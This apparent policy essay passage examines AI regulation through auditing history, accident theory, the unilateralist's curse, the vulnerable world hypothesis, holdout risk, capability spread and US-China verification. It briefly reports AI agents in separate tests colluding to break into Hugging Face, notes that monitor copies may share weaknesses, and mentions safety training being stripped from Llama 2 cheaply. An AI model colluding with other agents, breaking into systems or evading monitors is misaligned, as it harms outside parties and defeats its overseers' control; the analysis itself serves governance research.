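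These findings come from comparing audits of the same factories, so differences in how well factories are run can't easily explain them. But nobody rechecked these auditors' work the way the colleges did in Gujarat. A returning auditor might report fewer problems because they have become friendly with the managers, or because the factory fixed the problems they reported earlier. Short and colleagues allowed for the number of previous audits, which makes the second explanation less likely.

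Who paid the auditors had a modest effect, so a neutral source of money may not fix AI auditing on its own. Even in Gujarat, payment from a central fund was one part of a package. If the fund had paid auditors but let plants choose them, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient, because they would have wanted to be chosen again.

### Auditing the system instead of the danger

The accounting scholar Michael Power worried in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors were increasingly checking organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself, which he called the "control of control". Financial auditors can't check every transaction in a large company, so they learned to take samples and rely on the company's own controls. They would check, for example, that the company had a procedure for approving payments and that its staff followed it. Power argued that this way of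 working then spread to hospitals, universities and environmental protection, and that organisations rearranged their work to leave a trail auditors could follow.

A hospital might have a complete record of staff training and still give patients poor care. An auditor who examined only the record would reassure the public without learning much about the care. Power also noticed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people tend to demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing could have prevented it.

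Power's book offers an interpretation based largely on British institutions, and it doesn't measure how often audits fail this way. Gujarat's old system failed differently, because its auditors were supposed to measure the pollution itself and invented their readings. Checking controls can also be worthwhile, since it might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's misuse filters much sooner.

Still, AI seems unusually exposed to the problem Power described. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors to assess a company's controls, and under management-based regulation officials judge a company's planning. Neither requires anyone to show that the model is safe, largely because nobody knows how. An auditor can reduce the problem by attacking a control to see whether it holds, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.

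### Whether good organisation can prevent disaster

Even an honest auditor who finds every control working may be wrong to conclude that an accident is unlikely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling will eventually produce disasters, however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

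His main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling. Each step they took made sense given what their instruments showed, but part of the reactor core melted.

Perrow also doubted that extra safeguards would help much, because they add parts that can interact. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, each of which misses one attack in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss one attack in 10,000. But if they share a weakness that makes both fail in one attack in 1,000, both will miss about 11 in 10,000. When developers use copies of the same model to monitor each other, the copies are likely to share some weaknesses.

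Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called "high-reliability organisations", which ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Crews trained constantly, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and commanders praised people who reported their own mistakes. The researchers concluded that good organisation could do far more to prevent disaster than Perrow thought.

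The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and thought the record fitted Perrow's better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the archives, some of them partly caused by safety measures. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported a missile launched from Cuba after a training tape got mixed up with real signals.

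The disagreement is hard to settle because each side can explain almost any safety record. Perrow can attribute a plant's 30 years without an accident to luck, and the Berkeley researchers can say that a plant that has an accident had stopped being a high-reliability organisation. The Berkeley researchers also studied organisations that had already succeeded, so they could not show that others would succeed by copying those organisations.

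For AI, the conditions on the aircraft carriers matter more than which theory is right. The crews the Berkeley group studied knew their technology well, and nobody expected them to sacrifice safety to beat a competitor. Frontier developers work in much less favourable conditions, because they understand their models poorly, replace them within months and compete hard.

The Hugging Face breach had some of the complexity that Perrow described, since agents in supposedly separate tests found a way to work together. But it wasn't tightly coupled, because the first warning signs came weeks before the break-in. Letting any employee halt a test and rewarding those who reported problems might well have prevented the break-in. Both practices are inexpensive, and a developer could adopt them before the theory is settled.

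### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long let manufacturers' employees do some of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing pays them, and by the time it developed the 737 MAX it also selected and managed them.

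The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS originally had limited power and worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but it relied on a single sensor. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing the change to the FAA. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

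Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

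Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing made a poor design decision under competitive pressure from Airbus, and the FAA kept the MAX in service after it had seen the danger. The agency had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. But delegation made it easier for the agency to miss a dangerous change. A House committee reported that 39% of the employees doing delegated work who responded to a 2016 internal Boeing survey had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each such employee individually.

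An AI regulator would have the same shortage of experts and the same temptation to delegate. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least choose the delegates itself and require a new assessment whenever a developer substantially changes a model after testing. Reassessment would be a heavy burden because AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing redesigns aircraft.

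Governments could also ground the Boeing 737 MAX. An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The lessons about incentives should carry over best to AI. Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, whether they are measuring wastewater or testing a model. A large evaluator such as Accenture has a reputation to protect, but Duflo and colleagues warn that even in very concentrated American audit markets, reputation has not kept reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

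Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. The Gujarat trial began with 42 audit firms, and a plant could work with almost any of them, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models, and each needs time to learn how a company works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor with the same client for longer than a year. The supply-chain results suggest that a returning auditor may miss slightly more, but a loss of about 4% would be worth accepting if an evaluator needed a year to understand the company's systems. A regulator could assign evaluators for two or three years and then move them.

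Rechecks would work for questions with definite answers, such as whether a filter is running, and the regulator could base part of an evaluator's pay on the result. A recheck can't verify an estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, because that estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Accidents won't supply the missing measurement, because they are too rare to show how well a company is doing. King and Lenox used emissions partly for this reason. Suppose a careful AI developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The careful developer would get through ten years without a disaster 99% of the time, and the careless one about 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would still put the chance that it was careless at 48% after ten years without a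 disaster.

A regulator could instead test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a regulator could hide known faults in a model and its monitoring records, then decide how much to pay and trust evaluators based on how many they found. The test would not show how many real faults an evaluator had missed, and the regulator could plant only the kinds of fault that someone had already imagined.

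## Whether one developer outside the rules undoes them

Whether one developer outside the rules makes them fail depends mostly on who that developer is and how much risk it adds by itself. Evaluators can find faults only at developers that are required to let them in, and sceptics expect the dangerous model to come from one that isn't. Many of them conclude that the rules have failed if even one such developer remains.

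### Four kinds of holdout

The word "holdout" suggests a hostile state, but quite different actors can end up outside the rules.

| Holdout | Why the rules miss it | What still limits it | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that stays out of an agreement | Other governments can't punish its developers at home | Its supply of chips; its own fear of an accident | Bring it in, or restrict the chips |
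| A firm that breaks the law | Nobody has noticed, or nobody has acted | Fines, customers, its own employees | Inspection and protection for whistleblowers |
| A small group with an open-weight or stolen model | Nobody knows who it is | Money, computing power, skill | Better security, caution before publishing models, stronger defences |
| A law-abiding firm that uses an unreleased model internally | The duties begin at release | The firm's own caution | Redraft the law |

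The firm in the last row obeys every rule that applies to it, but it belongs in the table because an unreleased model can also harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A legislature can close this gap in the rules by amending them, without having to persuade a foreign government or find a hidden group. Until it does, the gap exists at every developer.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer wanted only the common good, one of them might still do something that the others rightly thought too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why with a short model:

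1. Each of *N* actors can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. Its true value to the world is *V*, which in this case is negative.
2. No actor knows *V*. Each forms an estimate, *V* + *d*, where *d* is a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low and is independent of the others' errors.
3. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Call the chance of this mistake *p*.
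4. Everyone holds back with probability (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*, so at least one actor goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

If each of ten actors has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 40%. With fifty actors it is 92%. Nobody in the model is selfish or optimistic by temperament. But the actor with the highest estimate decides for the whole group, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

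Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many people could have done so before him. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 40% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. Frontier developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they overlapped completely, ten developers would be no more likely to go wrong than one, and the figure would be 5%. The true figure for AI is somewhere in between, and nobody has estimated it. Commercial rivalry raises the risk, because a developer that expects to profit from a step will take it on a less favourable estimate.

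The curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something good. Suppose an AI treaty took effect only if all ten negotiating states ratified it, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing. A good treaty would fail about 40% of the time. A negotiator who requires every state to join first, in order to avoid holdouts, gives each state a veto.

### Whether actors can lift the curse

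Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to make this adjustment.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But they may not know who the others are, the evidence may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

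Each actor could instead adjust its own estimate, as a sensible bidder does, by asking what the step is worth assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one worked case, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an actor with one counterpart should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and an actor with three counterparts only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because agents who reason this way largely escape it. Few people could do the calculation, which also requires knowing roughly how many others face the same choice. But a rough version is still usable. For example, a company about to publish a kind of model that all its rivals have withheld could treat their restraint as evidence that it has missed something.

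Or the actors could keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act, by following existing law or taking a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February, where the attendees agreed on guidelines.

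One weakness of deferring to national law on AI, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, is that it moves the unilateralist's curse from developers to countries. The country with the most optimistic estimate will be the one that permits the step. If the decision is instead put to a vote and only those able to take the step can vote, it leaves out anyone who thought the step too dangerous and never developed the ability. A vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who declined to build frontier models for that reason, along with the billions of other people the result would affect.

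The best-known objection to a principle of conformity is that some people in history were right to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, admits that conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this "embarrassing for our argumentation". *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis as examples. It argues that society already discourages dissent in many ways, so a general principle of conformity would mostly slow progress.

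Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They neither show nor claim that conformity would have done more good than harm. The historical objection is strong against deference as a general habit, but weaker where the world couldn't recover from a mistake as it could from a wrong theory of the planets.

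The post argues that even with dangerous technology, people already understand the harm where caution is needed, as in sharing weapons designs, and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. But informed people disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and the curse is strongest where estimates vary most.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse but notes that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies, and Armstrong put future AI in all three categories. Ten years later, AI has some regulation, but no stage of it resembles a drug trial, which a product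 must pass before anyone can sell it.

Conformity could also do harm inside a company. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues worry that their principle would help already powerful groups stick together, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. An employee who deferred to colleagues about whether to report a dangerous model would usually keep quiet, and regulators rely on employees' reports to catch firms that break the law. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting outsiders as part of the group, so that the employee considers what the public would want and not just what colleagues think.

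### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Actors with bad intentions are a harder problem than well-meaning ones who misjudge. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

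Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Physicists did not know that in advance, and he thinks civilisation was lucky.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

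- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing something illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Which holdouts matter depends on the technology. If a downloadable model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, the danger would come from a small group that nobody can identify. If a technology rewards whoever uses it first, the danger comes from powerful states, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might work this way. He also describes a case with no holdout, in which a technology's danger is so well hidden that even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead with it.

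Bostrom thinks partial measures achieve little against the apocalyptic residual. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people chose to use it, and nobody knows where between one and ten thousand that number lies. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, halving the residual, meaning the number of people willing to use the weapon, lowers the probability of devastation by only log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

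He finds similar limits in other remedies, such as holding back particular technologies or assessing risks more carefully. General protection would require both extremely effective policing and a global authority able to make states cooperate. He illustrates the policing with a device that everybody wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI for analysis. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that the system might have to exist before the danger does, because international agreements can take decades and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning.

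Bostrom declines to give an overall verdict on this, though readers often take it as a recommendation. He calls it a considerable reason for stronger governance, in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to replace it.

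His critics mostly start from that warning. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a criticism contest, argues that states have committed most of history's worst massacres, so a global surveillance state might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. It favors speeding up technology in general instead, on the theory that nearly every dangerous invention has an antidote and faster progress shortens the wait for it. Good vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could replace surveillance as a defense against an engineered virus.

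*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* claims that nearly every danger has an antidote. A commenter objected that inventing an antidote is different from deploying it, which seems right. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. The essay's author replied that an antidote should count only if it is cheap enough to keep up with the threat. That definition is fair, but it makes the essay's claim much harder to believe.

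The essay argues more convincingly that a ban could leave a technology mainly with its most dangerous users. Its example is enriching uranium more cheaply with lasers, which would help both power stations and weapons programmes. If the United States or the UN banned the method, companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply, but North Korea might not. A ban on some line of AI research could have the same effect. Controls on equipment are less likely to have this effect because they don't depend on a holdout choosing to obey.

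Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to protecting "humanity" as a single thing. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry expect a global security elite to do so within existing hierarchies between states. Anyone proposing a world AI authority should answer this objection, since the countries with the most computing power would probably design it.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want destruction, so heavy surveillance could increase the number of people it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, or "black balls", before anyone develops them, but this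 would require overcoming Collingridge's information problem. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

A developer needs a great many specialised chips to train a leading model, so a government can watch data centres instead of everybody. Frontier AI therefore doesn't yet resemble the bomb made of glass and metal, but that could change as the same capability gets cheaper.

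### What a remaining gap does to the total risk

Partial coverage helps much more when the danger comes from a few large developers than when it comes from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and rules halve the risk at any developer that follows them.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe without rules | With rules |
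|---|---|---|
| All five obey | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Four obey and one ignores the rules | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| All five obey, but half of each one's risk arises before release, where the rules don't apply | 9.6% | 7.3% |
| Four obey; the fifth ignores the rules and has a 50% risk of its own | 53.9% | 52.0% |

With one ordinary holdout, the rules still deliver about four-fifths of the reduction that full compliance would bring, so the remaining gap doesn't mean that they fail. Bostrom himself partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, even though those efforts have always had holdouts.

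In the third row, every company obeys the law, but the law doesn't cover internal use. That gap leaves more risk than one company that ignores the law altogether. This result assumes that half the risk arises before release, and the true share could be much smaller or larger. Still, the gap deserves more attention than it usually gets, because sceptics and defenders of regulation both spend far more time on the rogue developer.

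The sceptics' inference does hold in some conditions, such as those in the last row, where the holdout is so dangerous that the rules on everyone else hardly matter. This could happen if one state recklessly pursued superintelligence while four careful companies filed their safety plans.

The rules could also increase the holdout's risk if researchers and customers moved there to escape them. In the second row, that risk would have to rise from 2% to more than 5.9% before the total risk was higher than with no rules. The holdout's risk could nearly triple, but anyone who predicts this needs evidence that enough work would move there to cause it.

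A third possibility is that there are many holdouts instead of one. If a thousand small groups each had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%, however carefully the five large developers behaved.

If the risks in the table recurred every year, a catastrophe would become more likely than not after about seven years without rules, and after about eleven and a half with rules and one holdout. That delay of four or five years would help a great deal if people used it to make AI safer or to bring the holdout in, but little otherwise.

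### How quickly a capability spreads

How many developers could stay outside the rules depends on how fast a capability spreads from the few that can afford to develop it to everyone else. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave rapid proliferation as one of three reasons for regulating frontier models, because people who obtain a copy of a model can get around the safeguards on the original.

The slowest route is to wait for training to become cheaper. If the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold a year, one that costs $1 billion today will come within a $10 million budget in about 4.2 years. With a tenfold yearly fall, it would take two years. A threefold fall is plausible, since Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year before counting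 cheaper chips.

During those four years, the leading developers already have the capability and can also use it to find and repair the weaknesses that a small group would later attack. This works reasonably well for software flaws, as long as people install the repairs. It helps less against a biological virus for which nobody can make a vaccine quickly.

Published models greatly shorten the wait. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the best open-weight models are still only months behind. Standard test scores may overstate their abilities, since developers can tune a model for the tests. But a small group that downloads such a model pays only to run it, not to train it. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a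 version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Publishing a model's weights is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, because it can't be undone and the first developer willing to do it decides for all the others. Howard's argument that open models help defenders is still persuasive for models that give attackers little help, but less so for more dangerous ones.

Distillation is a way to copy a model without having its weights. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent under $600 to make a small model called Alpaca from 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that such imitations picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation has improved since. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that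 a small model reasoned better after training on the outputs of the company's large model, R1, than after being trained directly with reinforcement learning.

A company that relies on distillation depends on other developers' progress. If rules slowed the leading developers, it would slow down too, once it had caught up with the best model it could access. Sceptics' warning that a holdout will race ahead therefore applies only to developers capable of original frontier work, and there are fewer of those. Unreleased models are also harder to distil, because outsiders can't query them. Keeping a powerful model internal thus slows its spread, but the legal rules for internal models are also the weakest.

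Hardware limits all these actors to some degree. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of those chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and about 15% was in China. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's total. A state outside an agreement would therefore need to buy, smuggle or learn to make many chips before it could lead.

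A small group needs far less computing power to run a model than a developer needs to train one. But a group with a few rented machines could not have matched the computing power behind the Hugging Face breach. Cloud companies could look for customers who suddenly try to rent that much.

### One scientist who broke a shared norm

In biology, a single scientist has already broken a rule that nearly everyone else accepted. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to do this before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also forbade it but carried no serious penalty. Many laboratories had the tools, so other researchers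 could not prevent the experiment by holding back themselves.

The response was fairly quick. The scientist's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. A third child had been born by then. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from March 2021, and that year a World Health Organization committee published recommendations for governing the technology. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature.

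The norm failed to stop the first violation, but it became stricter afterwards, and there was no rush of imitators. It may not last forever. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

The case is a reasonable guide to what might happen with an AI firm that broke the law, since the state knew who was responsible and could punish him. It is much less reassuring about a small group with a downloaded model, which would have no reason to announce itself. The damage was also limited to three children and their families. Regulators could take two years to respond because edited genes spread only when people have children, but a virus or a self-copying AI agent would spread too fast for that.

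Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan beforehand, and some urged him to stop, but none alerted the public or the authorities. Some later said they had not known whom to tell. An AI researcher who learns that a colleague at another company or in another country is about to do something reckless could easily face the same difficulty, because the incident reports that SB 53 requires come from the developer itself.

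## Whether rival states can reach an agreement and check it

Other governments can't punish a developer that a foreign state protects, so they have to persuade that state to restrain the developer. For frontier AI, this mostly means an agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to prefer slowing down to racing and believe that the other was slowing down too.

### What each side stands to gain

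Suppose two states each choose between racing and pacing, which means limiting how fast their developers advance. The table gives one state's payoffs in invented units. The other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other state paces | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

If one state races while the other paces itself, the racing state takes the lead, leaving the other with nothing. But racing also creates more danger, so the racing state does slightly worse than if both had paced themselves.

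Let *p* be the probability that the other state paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. A state that puts the chance at 80% expects 3.2 from pacing and 2.8 from racing. At 50% it expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. In this assurance game, two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

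The lone racer's payoff might be 5 instead of 3 if governments thought that a lead in AI would bring lasting military dominance. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the probability. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each when they could have had 4.

Verification helps in the assurance game because it raises *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the other state is pacing doesn't by itself give a state reason to pace, since it would get 5 from racing and only 4 from pacing. The parties also have to change the payoffs. Sanctions that cut a lone racer's payoff by 2, to 3, would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. If the other side would catch only half of all breaches, the sanctions would have to cut the payoff by 4 to have the same expected effect.

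Fast detection can help make pacing the better choice, even without sanctions. Suppose a state that paces has a 50% chance of noticing a breach early enough to start racing before it falls behind, in which case both states get 2. A lone pacer then averages 1 instead of 0, and a lone racer averages 3.5 instead of 5, so pacing is again the better choice once *p* is above two thirds. How early inspectors would notice a breach therefore matters as much as whether they would notice it.

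### Why Chatham House expects deadlock

Chatham House describes a situation close to the prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington and Beijing each believe that superintelligence would give the winner an advantage no rival could match and that losing the race would threaten their existence. It argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty because it can regulate that industry at home at any time, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

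It also does not expect anyone else to break the deadlock. Many developing countries want access to AI more than they want rules, and they depend on the two leading states for it. The UN works by consensus, which tends to weaken its agreements. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they might not accept the same evidence that a danger exists or that someone has broken a promise.

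A treaty would be worth having for the United States because Congress can restrain OpenAI but not DeepSeek, so the argument about American incentives is weaker than it looks. China's objection to inspections is more serious, though how serious depends on what inspectors would need to see.

Chatham House concludes that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, gives this some support. But a crisis would have to frighten both governments and still leave them able to respond, and nobody can control how severe it is. Governments could at least draft the texts and test the inspection methods beforehand, so that an agreement would be ready to sign.

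### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made a little progress since Chatham House wrote. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little.

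Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", and it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

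The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, immediately set a limit on such talks, writing in a post that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In a 10 November speech on what Washington wanted from its dialogue with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release. The next exchange was due by the end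 of November, but a week after Bessent's speech neither government had announced when it would take place, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent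 says* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

By early December the two governments had a dialogue, a channel without public rules, and a military understanding that only one of them had described in detail. None of this limits what either country's developers may train. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the dispute over chips still unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

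The incident channel could still be valuable. If agents in an American company's test broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack. A prompt explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. EconoTimes reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

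The two countries also disagree about where to negotiate. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese and foreign experts produced for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends a framework centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, and also opposes the UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework.

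### How one state could check another

An agreement to limit AI training is easier to check than one about intentions, because inspectors can look for the chips used for it.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Each new chip could have a unique identity in a shared registry, and its owner would report every sale or move. This is practical because so few companies make chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of nuclear equipment or material that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Chips sold before the registry existed would be harder to track. Governments would have to find them through sales records, compulsory reporting and intelligence work, and export controls have given some buyers a reason to hide them.

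Inspectors would then visit data centres to check whether the chips were where the registry listed them and whether anyone had tampered with them. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. But sampling works only at sites that inspectors know about.

Monitoring electricity use can help them find the rest. The table assumes that an H100, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a yardstick, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

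| H100-equivalent chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months | 140 megawatts |

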